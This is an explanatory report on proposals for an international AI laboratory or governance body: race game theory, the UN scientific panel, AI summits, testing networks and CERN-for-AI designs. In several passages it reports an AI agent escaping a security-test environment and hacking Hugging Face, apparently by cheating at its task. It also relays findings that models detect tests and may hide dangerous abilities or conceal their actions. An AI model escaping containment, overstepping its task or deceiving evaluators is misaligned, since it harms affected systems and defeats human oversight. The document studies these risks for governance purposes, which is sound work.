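# Proposals for an International AI Laboratory or Governance Body, and South Africa's Push for Global AI Governance

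## What is an international AI body for?

An international AI body is an organisation, treaty or standing arrangement through which several states study, develop, test or regulate artificial intelligence together. Researchers and companies have proposed such bodies since the late 2010s, usually by analogy with CERN, the European physics laboratory; the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites; or the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses research for governments. States now make proposals too. In September 2026 President Cyril Ramaphosa of South Africa asked BRICS, a group of emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, to set up an international mechanism for the independent scientific evaluation of AI, as Mzekandaba reported in *Ramaphosa warns against ‘reckless’ AI approach* (2026).

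Most proposals concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Building these models takes a great deal of compute. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) defines compute as the chips, data centres and electricity that a laboratory runs. Laboratories use the same chips to serve customers, train stronger models and research safety. The size of a training run is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each a single piece of arithmetic such as one multiplication. FLOP here measures the total work done, not the speed of the machine. Several proposals use a compute limit to decide which models a rule covers.

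### Why one state's rules fall short

A state can license its own AI developers, but its residents can still use models built abroad and be harmed by attacks or accidents that begin there. For that reason, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) argue in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* that national regulation may fail to manage the risks of AI even within the country that adopts it. They cite estimates that the compute cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years, so many more companies will be able to afford capabilities that only a few can afford today. Governments that regulate strictly also face the complaint that they are handing the lead to a rival.

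One reason for international cooperation, separate from AI's dangers, is to widen access to the technology. Many societies lack the computing power and trained people to use advanced AI, and developers may refuse to export it to countries whose rules they find unsuitable.

National rules sometimes reach across borders, so a single state is not powerless. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review from LawAI (Maas and Villalobos, 2023), lists several alternatives to founding a new body. A state can restrict exports of chips that others need. A large market can set rules that foreign firms then follow everywhere, which is known as the Brussels effect. Governments can also apply existing international law to AI or give existing organisations new tasks. But the first two options depend on having a chip industry or a very large market, and most states have neither.

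### The collective-action problem

Suppose two states, A and B, each choose between restraint and racing to build more powerful AI. The payoffs below are invented. Higher is better, and A's payoff comes first.

| Version 1 (invented payoffs) | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 4, 4 | 0, 6 |
| A races | 6, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 6 by racing and only 4 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and nothing by holding back. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does. B faces the same choice, so in this prisoner's dilemma both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 4 each by holding back.

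If hurried development carries a serious risk of a disaster that would ruin the winner too, a lone racer can expect only 3, while the other numbers stay the same.

| Version 2 (invented payoffs) | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A now prefers restraint if B restrains, and still prefers racing if B races. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, because neither state gains by switching on its own. Game theorists call this a stag hunt or a coordination game. If B restrains with probability q, restraint is worth 4q to A and racing is worth 3q + (1 − q), or 1 + 2q. A therefore does better by restraining when q is greater than one half.

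*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) recounts that the political scientist Robert Jervis used both versions in 1978 to analyse the security dilemma, in which a state that arms for its own safety alarms its neighbours.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models when an AI race is a prisoner's dilemma and when it is a coordination game. The first state to build human-level general AI receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B. Two states moving at the same speed are equally likely to come first. If one accelerates alone, the slower state's chance falls to x and the faster state's rises to 1 − x. Acceleration by either state imposes a loss of c on both, which represents catastrophe. A state that accelerates against a careful rival therefore gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) and loses c. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if the gain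 is larger and a coordination game if c is larger. For example, if A − B is 100 and x is 0.2, the gain is 30, so a c of 20 makes the race a prisoner's dilemma and a c of 40 makes it a coordination game.

Mutual racing stays stable in this model however large the cost c becomes, because c is the same whether one state accelerates or both do. Once a rival is racing, joining in adds no danger. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) does not assume this. In its model, a racing state that wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a state that pauses still has some chance of winning safely. If two evenly matched states compete in a winner-takes-all contest, and technological uncertainty takes the lower of the paper's two values, the formulas make a mutual pause stable once a catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. Above about 8.9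 times, each state should pause even if the other races. With the higher uncertainty value, the two thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, because racing is less tempting when a state is less sure that racing will bring victory.

This analysis does not establish which game the United States and China are playing, because the 15% is a judgement drawn from surveys of researchers and nobody has measured c. Governments act on their beliefs about c, which can change.

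### What information, verification and side-payments change

In Version 1, learning that B will restrain gives A no reason to do the same, because A would get 6 by racing. Information about the danger can turn Version 1 into Version 2 if it persuades both governments that a lone racer can expect 3 rather than 6. In Version 2, what the governments mainly lack is information about each other. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two competing firms and think the results may carry over to states. Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a time before deploying them, because a firm that cheats can build a longer lead before the other responds.

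Verification means checking from evidence that a party keeps its promise. In Version 1, it works only if discovery has consequences. Suppose inspectors catch a secret racer with probability d, early enough for the other state to start racing too. The secret racer's expected payoff is then 6(1 − d) + d, or 6 − 5d, which falls below the 4 from honest restraint once d exceeds 40%. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) likewise argues that verification lowers the value of defecting by making a large lead harder to build. Inspectors have an easier job in Version 2 because they need only raise each state's confidence in the other above one half, which imperfect inspection may do.

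A pause also becomes harder to police the longer it lasts, because chips keep accumulating. In Gan's example, a follower six months behind initially needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. After a 24-month pause, a secret restart would close the same gap in under six months. The agreement is worth its monitoring costs until month 18.9. Halving those costs extends this to month 31.8, and doubling them makes the agreement not worthwhile even at the start. The inputs are hypothetical, so these dates deserve little trust, but it is more believable that inspection has to get faster or cheaper as compute grows. Gan also counts only the resources that monitoring consumes. States may be more afraid that inspectors will steal their secrets, which is one explanation for why arms control is so rare.

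A side-payment is a benefit that a state receives only if it shows restraint. In Version 1, a benefit worth more than 2 points makes restraint the better choice whatever the other state does. In Version 2, anything above 1 point is enough, and even half a point lowers the confidence A needs from 50% to 25%. The benefit most often proposed is hardware. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), for example, treats access to advanced chips as a key incentive to join each of the four institutions it explores. Ho and colleagues add access to AI models and a penalty borrowed from aviation. Members would refuse AI imports from countries without certification, much as states close their airspace to flights from uncertified jurisdictions. Offers like these should work best on states that cannot make frontier AI themselves. States that already have the chips and the models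 have the least to gain, though their restraint matters most.

### What a body could do

An "international AI body" could have any of at least six jobs. The usual classification comes from two 2023 reviews whose categories overlap. Ho and colleagues list eight functions and group them into four possible institutions. Maas and Villalobos sort 49 proposals into seven models.

| Function | Model in Maas and Villalobos | Institution in Ho and colleagues | Precedent |
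|---|---|---|---|
| Assess evidence | Scientific consensus-building | Commission on Frontier AI | IPCC |
| Set standards | Political consensus-building and norm-setting; coordination of policy and regulation | Advanced AI Governance Organization | International Civil Aviation Organization |
| Inspect | Enforcement of standards or restrictions | Advanced AI Governance Organization (possibly) | IAEA |
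| Do research | International joint research | AI Safety Project | CERN |
| Respond to emergencies | Stabilisation and emergency response | None | World Health Organization's emergency warnings |
| Share benefits | Distribution of benefits or access | Frontier AI Collaborative | Gavi, the vaccine alliance |

Each job affects a different part of the payoff problem. Assessment can change what governments believe about c. Standards define what counts as restraint, which is necessary for telling who has cheated. Inspection makes cheating more likely to be discovered, and shared benefits are side-payments.

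Models differ on whether safety research discourages racing. In the model of Abraham and colleagues, work that made hurried development safer would lower c, which makes racing more attractive. The two dynamic models give the opposite result. Fudenberg and Koh find that faster safety progress favours restraint, and in Gan's example verified safety research on both sides extends the agreement from month 18.9 to month 25.5. The effect depends on whether the research makes a race easier to survive, which encourages racing, or makes a pause more productive, which helps the pause last.

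The word "research" also covers very different proposals. Ho and colleagues' AI Safety Project would study how to make models reliable and hard to misuse, while their Frontier AI Collaborative might build or buy frontier models for its members. Maas and Villalobos's joint-research model includes both kinds of laboratory, as well as proposals for a single project with a monopoly on the most dangerous AI development. A government could easily join a safety research project but refuse to join a monopoly project.

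Every function has a known weakness. An assessment panel needs research to assess. The IPCC report that Ho and colleagues cite drew on 14,000 papers, but the risks of advanced AI had no comparable literature when they wrote. Standards negotiated among many states take a long time to agree and may be only as strict as the least willing state will accept. A safety laboratory could draw experts away from the companies that have the dangerous systems, and those companies may not give it access to their best models. Emergency response may come too late if a harmful system is already running. A body that shares frontier AI widely may also spread its dangerous uses, and access alone does little for a country without the infrastructure or skills to use it.

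### Who is bound, and how

The legal form is a separate choice. A treaty organisation, such as the World Health Organization, is founded on an agreement that binds the states that ratify it, and it has permanent staff and governing bodies that can act between summits. Its rules usually apply to companies only through the national laws its members pass.

A framework convention also binds its parties, but at first mainly to aims and to procedures such as meeting and reporting. Later protocols add detailed duties, and each protocol binds only the states that accept it. The UN climate convention works this way. Maas and Villalobos describe a proposal to copy it for AI, in which the first enforceable rules would come in a later protocol.

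In a network of national bodies, agencies agree to share methods and results. The network binds no state, and any power an agency has over a company comes from its own country's law. One example is the international network of AI safety institutes, which governments agreed to form at the Seoul summit in May 2024. A voluntary declaration is not legally binding. Roussel and colleagues note that 28 countries signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in November 2023. Those countries would face only political consequences for ignoring it.

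A declaration achieves nothing in Version 1 because it doesn't change the payoffs, but it might help in Version 2 if the signatories believe one another. Treaties can do more, but they take longer, and Maas and Villalobos observe that US policy has been moving away from them towards non-binding agreements. Loose arrangements sometimes develop into formal institutions, as when the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade gradually became the World Trade Organization. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicts that several overlapping institutions, rather than a single body, will govern AI.

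### Why the calls multiplied in 2026

An earlier wave of calls came in 2023, when three founders of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, proposed an IAEA for superintelligence and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, supported the idea. The second wave followed an accident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. During a security test, an AI agent, a program that pursues a goal through many steps on its own, escaped from a closed environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source models and datasets, as Cameron reported in *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* (2026). OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented". Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity, told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, that the agent had not gone rogue but had done what OpenAI asked, by cheating. If he is right,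 the failure lay in the task and the containment, which testing standards and incident reporting could address.

The political effects came quickly. In August OpenAI said it would pause much of its model development for two weeks to strengthen its defences, according to reports that Mzekandaba cites. In September Dario Amodei, head of its rival Anthropic, called for slowing the development of frontier AI, and the heads of other leading American AI firms voiced support. More than 1,300 computer scientists asked the US government to back an international effort to build the tools for slowing it. Fudenberg and Koh record that critics replied that government intervention could mostly protect incumbent firms and their profits.

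The UN General Assembly opened its high-level meetings later that month. Aguirre's *Statement* (2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a halt to the most dangerous AI development, lists the events that followed. On 21 September the UN's new scientific panel on AI, citing the Hugging Face attack, warned that safeguards were "unravelling". The same day, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. On 22 September Guterres called for "responsible pacing", while President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. On 23 September Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Hugging Face's Clément Delangue briefed the Security Council and asked for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents.

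## Which international AI bodies exist already?

Most international bodies that work on frontier AI are new. Governments held the first AI summit in November 2023, and their testing institutes first met as a network a year later. The UN panel that warned of unravelling safeguards in September 2026 had first met only six months earlier. These bodies gather evidence, compare methods and issue statements. Of the organisations described here, only the European Union has legal power over AI developers, and only for models on the European market.

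### The UN advisory body and the agency it did not recommend

UN Secretary-General António Guterres convened a High-level Advisory Body on AI in October 2023 to recommend how the world should govern the technology. The UN chose its 39 members, from 33 countries, out of more than 2,000 nominations, according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*. They served as individuals, not as representatives of governments or employers. IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations, counts more than 50 consultation sessions over the following year.

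*Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, made seven recommendations: an international scientific panel, a twice-yearly policy dialogue, an exchange for technical standards, a network for training officials and researchers, a global fund for countries short of computing power and skills, a framework for governing training data, and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat. These proposals would help states assess evidence, set standards and share benefits, but none of them provides for inspection.

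The members considered an international AI agency. Forecasts of AI's effects ranged from abundance to human extinction, and the members did not claim to know which was right. They concluded that states might need an institution with powers to monitor, verify and enforce if the risks became more serious and more concentrated. They acknowledged that waiting was risky, because AI develops so fast that a response to a visible threat may come too late. They therefore proposed starting with scientific assessment and regular talks, which could give governments early warning.

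### How the UN built the scientific panel

States took up the first two recommendations within days. In September 2024 they agreed in the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital cooperation, to create a scientific panel and a dialogue on AI governance. They settled the details eleven months later in the UN General Assembly resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). Assembly records show that states adopted it without a vote on 26 August 2025.

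The resolution gives the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI 40 members, who serve three-year terms. The General Assembly appoints them from candidates the Secretary-General recommends after an open call. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees may not serve. The panel must publish one report a year synthesising existing research, and it may add shorter briefs on particular themes. Its reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so it can tell governments that a safeguard does not work but cannot tell them to ban the model it protects. The panel's mandate excludes military AI and gives it no right to obtain documents from companies.

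More than 2,600 people were candidates for the panel, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. This time the Assembly voted because the United States, which objected to the panel's creation, requested it. On 12 February 2026 the Assembly approved Guterres's list by 117 votes to 2. According to the United Nations record, Paraguay and the United States voted against it, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 of the UN's 193 member states recorded no position, so the panel has broad but not near-universal support.

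The panel has two American and two Chinese members, the most the rules allow from any one country, and one South African, the computer scientist Vukosi Marivate. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of modern AI, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The resolution requires one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country.

The panel has no guaranteed budget of its own. The Secretary-General must support it from existing resources, and governments, companies and foundations may donate. The donors named in its first report are Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic organisation.

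### What the panel found, and what Geneva did with it

The members had about three months to write that report, which the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published in July 2026 as a preliminary assessment. It reflects broad agreement among the members, although none of them has to endorse every point. Its central finding on governance is that frontier developers largely design the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mostly receive the results that developers choose to share. Medicines and aircraft have to pass independent assessment, but the panel concludes that assurance of AI safety depends largely on the developer's goodwill.

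Published test scores do not reliably show what a model can do. A model may have memorised the answers to a public test during training, and top models now score almost perfectly on a growing number of tests, so those scores no longer distinguish a very capable model from a better one. Some models also detect when they are being tested and could hide a dangerous ability until after their release.

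The panel also found that in 2025 the United States held 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, China held 15%, and all other countries together held 10%. Private companies produced 91% of notable models that year. The panel cites a UN estimate that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the major discussions of AI governance.

Governments therefore face what the panel calls an "evidence dilemma". They can make rules before the evidence is good, or wait for better evidence and find it is too late to act. The panel found over 40 types of governance instrument already in use, from binding laws to company codes of ethics, and reported that these rarely include measurement of their real-world effects.

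For this report, the panel reviewed other people's research and ran no tests. Its main complaint is that outsiders cannot see enough of the leading models. The panel can show that independent evaluation is weak, but it is poorly placed to judge how dangerous any unreleased model is.

The report went to the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the UN held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The Dialogue is a meeting of governments, companies, researchers and campaigners that lasts at most two days. It is held once a year, though the advisory body had wanted two meetings a year. L'Orient Today's *UN chief urges global AI governance, warns against letting technology 'vibe-code' future* (2026) reported that Guterres opened the first one by calling for a global governance system and warning against letting AI "vibe-code" the future. Vibe-coding means letting an AI write software from a loose description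 without closely checking the result.

Under the 2025 resolution, each Dialogue formally produces a summary by its two co-chairs, and governments do not negotiate a treaty there. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page lists the second Dialogue for May 2027 in New York. That meeting could produce slightly more, because the resolution requires its co-chairs to consult governments and seek "common understandings" on priorities. These will inform a review of the Global Digital Compact during the Assembly session that opens in September 2027. The review may also determine whether the panel and the Dialogue continue on their present terms.

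### The "unravelling" warning and its critics

The first thematic brief from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI dealt with the Hugging Face break-in. In the brief's summary, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio names three conditions that could together lead to a loss of control: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. He says all three came together in a real system in the summer of 2026. The panel uses "loss of control" to mean that people can no longer count on being able to steer an autonomous AI system, limit what it does or shut it down.

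"Unravelling" describes the traditional approach to safeguards, in which an engineer usually assumes that whatever is behind a barrier will not study it and plan a way around it. The panel is concerned that capable agents may do both, and that current training methods can lead them to adopt their own goals and conceal their actions. If so, more barriers of the same type will not be enough. The panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it also does not treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable.

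Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that the panel treated a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery. They would prefer that governments use corporate liability, which is older and better tested than any method for aligning an AI model. The criticism is only partly fair, because the panel does say the immediate lesson is that "basic cybersecurity practices" were neglected. But it calls the agent's goals the graver concern, which moves attention away from the company that set the task and built the system meant to contain the agent. The two explanations also lead to different remedies. Governments can already hold a company liable for careless containment, but nobody yet has a reliable way to stop training from producing unwanted goals.

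A separate complaint is about the panel's independence. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed. Readers need to know about such ties, although they do not make a finding wrong, and excluding everyone with links to the industry would deprive the panel of much of the relevant expertise. The resolution requires members to disclose conflicts of interest when nominated and throughout their terms. It requires donations to be published, but not these disclosures.

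### What Guterres is asking for

Guterres called for "responsible pacing" on 22 September in his last address to the General Assembly (Slodkowski, 2026, *UN chief calls for AI curbs and end to wars*). He had explained his reasoning six days earlier, saying that voluntary pauses that are "isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied" would not solve the problem, according to *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) from Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency. This fits the payoffs in Version 1 of the race described earlier, where a state that pauses alone gets nothing while its rival gets 6.

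At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, Guterres asked states to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent and credible oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). AFP's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) lists his suggested starting points as safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he told the Security Council the next day that states should agree on common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to evaluate and verify risks, and that accountability must extend to the companies.

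This goes well beyond what his advisory body recommended in 2024, since it had reserved powers such as verification and oversight for a time of greater danger. Guterres can only ask for it, and his term ends on 31 December 2026, so the deadline will fall during his successor's term. The proposal could advance through the New York Dialogue in May 2027 and the review that follows, both already on the UN's calendar, although "common understandings" would fall far short of a working inspectorate.

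### Bodies outside the UN

The International AI Safety Report is the initiative most similar to the UN panel and is slightly older. Governments commissioned it at the first AI summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. More than 100 experts contributed to the second full edition, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD (a group of mostly rich economies) each nominated an adviser, but the experts had full discretion over the content. The report covers the capabilities, risks and safeguards of general-purpose AI. The UN panel covers a wider range of subjects, including jobs, languages, human rights and development.

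Bengio leads the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The panel also cites the Safety Report for the evidence dilemma and for the claim that safety assurance depends on developers' goodwill. A government that finds the same conclusion in both documents should not count it as two independent confirmations. The UN panel adds political standing, because the General Assembly appointed its members and they come from all regions.

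The summits that began at Bletchley continued in Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. Each host government sets the agenda, and the summits have no permanent staff. The first meeting focused mainly on safety, but later hosts gave more attention to investment and development. The United States and Britain declined to sign the Paris statement.

Of the summits, Seoul came closest to restraining developers. Sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks with thresholds for severe risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The companies choose the thresholds themselves. Two years later, the UN panel observed that developers still define such limits without standardised evaluation or external verification.

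The Special Summit on AI Safety, the Barbados meeting where Guterres set his deadline, linked AI safety to wider access to the technology. Xinhua reports that participants called for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control, and for regional pools of AI chips that would give every country a basic level of computing power. The summit's final document, the Bridgetown Call to Action, urges governments, companies and foundations to invest in the global South but doesn't commit any of them to a specific amount.

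Only the network of government testing institutes does hands-on technical work. It first met in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which describes the work more exactly and drops the word "safety". The network's ten founding members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. China is not among them, and Kenya is the only African country.

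Its most useful work is joint testing. In the first exercise, institutes from the United States, Britain and Singapore tested Llama 3.1, a model made by Meta. Later exercises covered more languages and AI agents. This work matters because an agreement that depends on test results can't work if two competent laboratories get different results from the same model. Llama was convenient to test because Meta had published its weights, the numbers that determine the model's behaviour, so anyone could run it. To test an unreleased model, an institute normally needs the developer's consent.

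### Who can require, test or stop

Unlike most of these organisations, the EU can make law, because its members have given it that power. Its AI Act lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself, and restrict them or withdraw them from the market in the EU's 27 member countries. A company can still train and sell the same model outside the EU.

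| Body | Require information from a developer? | Test a model? | Stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | No | No, it reviews existing research | No |
| Global Dialogue | No | No | No |
| International AI Safety Report | No | No, it reviews existing research | No |
| AI summits | No, they collect voluntary promises | No | No |
| Testing network | No, though a member may have powers under its own law | Yes, if the model is public or the developer gives access | No |
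| European Commission | Yes | Yes | Yes, on the EU market |

The table supports the complaint that international AI bodies only talk. Defenders of these bodies reply that countries need shared evidence before they can agree on rules, and point to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Marks & Clerk, a law firm, describes the new UN panel as something like "an IPCC for AI" and wonders whether governments will act on its conclusions.

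The climate panel's record partly supports both sides. Two UN agencies created it in 1988, it published its first assessment in 1990, and governments signed the UN climate convention in 1992. The panel had no power to regulate, so this is good evidence that a purely advisory body can help to start a treaty. Industrialised countries did not accept binding targets until the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which came into force in 2005. By the panel's own estimate, the world emitted 54% more greenhouse gas in 2019 than in 1990. Emissions might have risen further without the panel, but three decades of agreed evidence clearly did not produce enough action.

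AI leaves less time for this sequence. The UN panel cites a study which found that the length of software tasks leading AI systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. Even at the slower rate, that length would double 12 times in seven years, the time between the first climate assessment and Kyoto. The trend is not a reliable forecast that far ahead, but a treaty negotiated at the pace of the climate talks would cover systems that developers had long since replaced.

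The AI panel can work faster than the climate panel it was modelled on. Governments approve the climate panel's main summaries line by line, which slows publication but makes the findings hard for them to disown. Neither UN officials nor governments approve the AI panel's findings, and it published its brief on the Hugging Face break-in about two months after OpenAI disclosed the incident. However, governments can more easily disown findings they never had to approve.

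A more serious difference is who controls the evidence. Climate scientists can measure the atmosphere without an oil company's permission, but much of the evidence about frontier AI is held by a few companies, in unreleased models, internal test results and incident logs. Those companies don't have to give any of it to the UN panel or the Safety Report. "Evidence first" is therefore only partly right for AI, because while governments can reasonably wait for better evidence before they agree on when to stop a release, they will need some rules on disclosure and access for testers to get that evidence.

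## How would a shared AI laboratory work?

A shared AI laboratory is a research centre that several states fund and govern together, while everyone else remains free to build AI. Governments that cannot get evidence from private companies could use it to build and study their own AI models. Supporters usually call the idea a "CERN for AI", after the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva. CERN is a good model for pooling money and people, but it offers little guidance on handling a commercial product that spies want to steal.

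### How CERN works

Twelve European countries founded CERN by treaty in 1954. Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens write in *The European Commission is playing with words* that these countries were losing their best scientists to the United States and that none could match the superpowers alone. Hoos and Irgens lead CAIRNE, a European confederation of AI laboratories that wants governments to create a similar laboratory for AI.

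Each member state sends two delegates to CERN's Council, one for its government and one for its scientists, and has one vote. The Council sets the budget and appoints the director-general, who runs the laboratory from day to day. Members pay according to national income and together contribute about 1.3 billion Swiss francs a year.

CERN employs fewer than 3,000 people, most of whom build and run its machines. More than 10,000 visiting scientists, paid by their own universities and institutes, design the experiments and analyse the data. A physicist from a small country can therefore use an accelerator that the country could never afford, and later take the skills home. CERN's convention rules out military work and requires the organisation to publish its results or make them generally available.

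Hoos and Irgens credit CERN's success to its treaty, which keeps funding stable for decades, and to its independence from industry and from any single government. They write that CERN takes only public funding to protect its decisions from private interests. They also value its single site, which brings together enough people and equipment to solve problems that scattered groups could not.

### What changes when the subject is AI

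CERN's members lose little by publishing what they find, because discoveries like the Higgs boson aren't commercial products. A shared AI laboratory would produce models, which can be sold. If it gives them away, companies in non-member states can use them too, and taxpayers may ask what they paid for. If it sells them, the members have to agree on who owns what.

CERN's equipment also lasts much longer than AI chips. Its Council approved the Large Hadron Collider in 1994, the machine started in 2008, and CERN plans to run it into the early 2040s. AI chips last about four years on average, so a laboratory that took 14 years to build its first computer would miss three generations of hardware.

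Several AI firms pay researchers more than a public body normally can and own more computing power, whereas physicists could not join a company that was building a bigger accelerator when CERN was founded in 1954. In October 2026, CERN signed a statement of intent with one of these firms, the French company Mistral, to build a model trained on billions of simulated particle collisions (Constantin, 2026, *CERN and Mistral plan an AI foundation model for particle physics*).

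### From an op-ed to a blueprint

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist at New York University, made an early case for a shared AI laboratory in the New York Times in July 2017. He thought university laboratories were too small for the hardest problems and companies preferred narrow, profitable ones. He envied CERN, which had thousands of scientists and billions in funding and shared its results with the world. OpenAI, by comparison, had about 50 staff at the time. Marcus proposed an international mission to teach machines to read, which would make AI "a public good, rather than the property of a privileged few".

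Private companies have since taught machines to read, which weakens the technical half of Marcus's argument. His concern about ownership still applies, because a few companies own the results. Later campaigns have relied more on that concern and on Europe's dependence on foreign technology.

In July 2024 Ursula von der Leyen promised a CERN for AI while seeking a second term as president of the European Commission, according to Science|Business' *EU's AI science plan gets mixed reception* (2025). Also in 2024, the International Center for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, estimated that a CERN for AI would cost €30–35 billion over three years. In *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, two of its researchers, Reddel and Pataki, criticized earlier proposals for focusing narrowly on the use of AI in science. They wanted Europe to build advanced general-purpose AI as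 well.

### The Centre for Future Generations' design

In early 2025, the think tank, now called the Centre for Future Generations, published a detailed plan, *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025). The plan gives the laboratory the tasks of developing the science of trustworthy general-purpose AI and speeding up uses of AI that benefit society. The laboratory's research would fall into four areas.

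- Foundational programmes would study how models work inside and look for ways to guarantee limits on what they do.
- Scaling programmes would use the methods that succeed to train large models.
- Applied programmes would turn those models to problems such as cyber defence or running an electricity grid on renewable power.
- Hardware programmes would design efficient chips, including tamper-resistant features that could help verify how people use them.

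Foundational work would receive at least 25% of spending on computing and staff, because the authors expect money to drift towards quick results otherwise.

The laboratory would organise its research more like ARPA, the American military agency that created the forerunner of the internet, than like CERN. A programme director would spend three months refining a plan and defending it before independent experts. If the plan passed, the director would have five to seven years and wide freedom to hire people, award grants and choose partners. Under the proposal, a failure rate of about 90% would be acceptable if the successes were important enough.

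Critics fear that a shared laboratory would spread dangerous knowledge, since a method for finding software flaws helps attackers as well as defenders. Petropoulos and colleagues propose two security tiers in response. Universities and companies across the member states could work on lower-tier programmes, while in-house teams would run upper-tier programmes in secure buildings, with very little outside collaboration. The laboratory would also release its models more cautiously as they became more capable. It would publish the early ones openly, license riskier ones to approved firms, and run the most dangerous ones only on its own computers, so that customers never held a copy.

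This answer is reasonable but incomplete. Separate tiers limit what most researchers can see, but every full member would have access to the upper tier, so the security of its secrets would depend on the least careful member. The design also gives up much of CERN's openness in the most important work.

A board of political representatives, one from each country, would appoint the executive director and approve major decisions about building and releasing models. A country's voting power could depend partly on how much it had invested, whereas CERN gives every member an equal vote. Two panels of independent experts would advise the board, one on whether the laboratory was keeping to its mission and the other on the safety of scaling up and releasing models. Companies could advise but not govern. The argument for having politicians rather than scientists on the board is that AI is already political,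 and that it is better for governments to exert influence openly than covertly.

Membership would have two levels. Full members would vote, pay more and have access to upper-tier work. The founders would be EU and other European Economic Area states, Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Partial members would pay less and take part only in less sensitive research and cloud services. A country such as South Africa would probably join as a partial member, if at all, and so would have no vote on what the laboratory built.

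About €25 billion of the €30–35 billion would go on data centres. The EU, national governments and companies would supply most of the money in advance, and the laboratory could later earn more from licences and spare computing time. Hoos and Irgens would object to the private share, because they regard purely public funding as one reason CERN succeeded.

### Would it be too slow?

Treaties take years to negotiate, which Petropoulos and colleagues accept would be too slow for AI. They instead recommend a Joint Undertaking, a type of public-private research body that the EU can set up under existing law. EuroHPC, the Joint Undertaking that runs Europe's shared supercomputers, began work ten months after the European Commission proposed it.

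That reply is convincing about founding a laboratory, but less so about running it. The authors themselves report that EuroHPC had only 36 staff in 2023 and missed its recruitment target for that year, which it blamed on a shortage of administrators and difficulty finding specialists. They think a new body could avoid this by offering competitive salaries and not copying the hiring restrictions EuroHPC chose to adopt.

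An EU body is faster to set up, but it depends more on the Union's budget rounds and on the Commission than CERN does, whose members commit to at least seven years of funding. Hoos and Irgens want a coalition of states to found the laboratory so that the Commission cannot control it.

### What the EU has funded since

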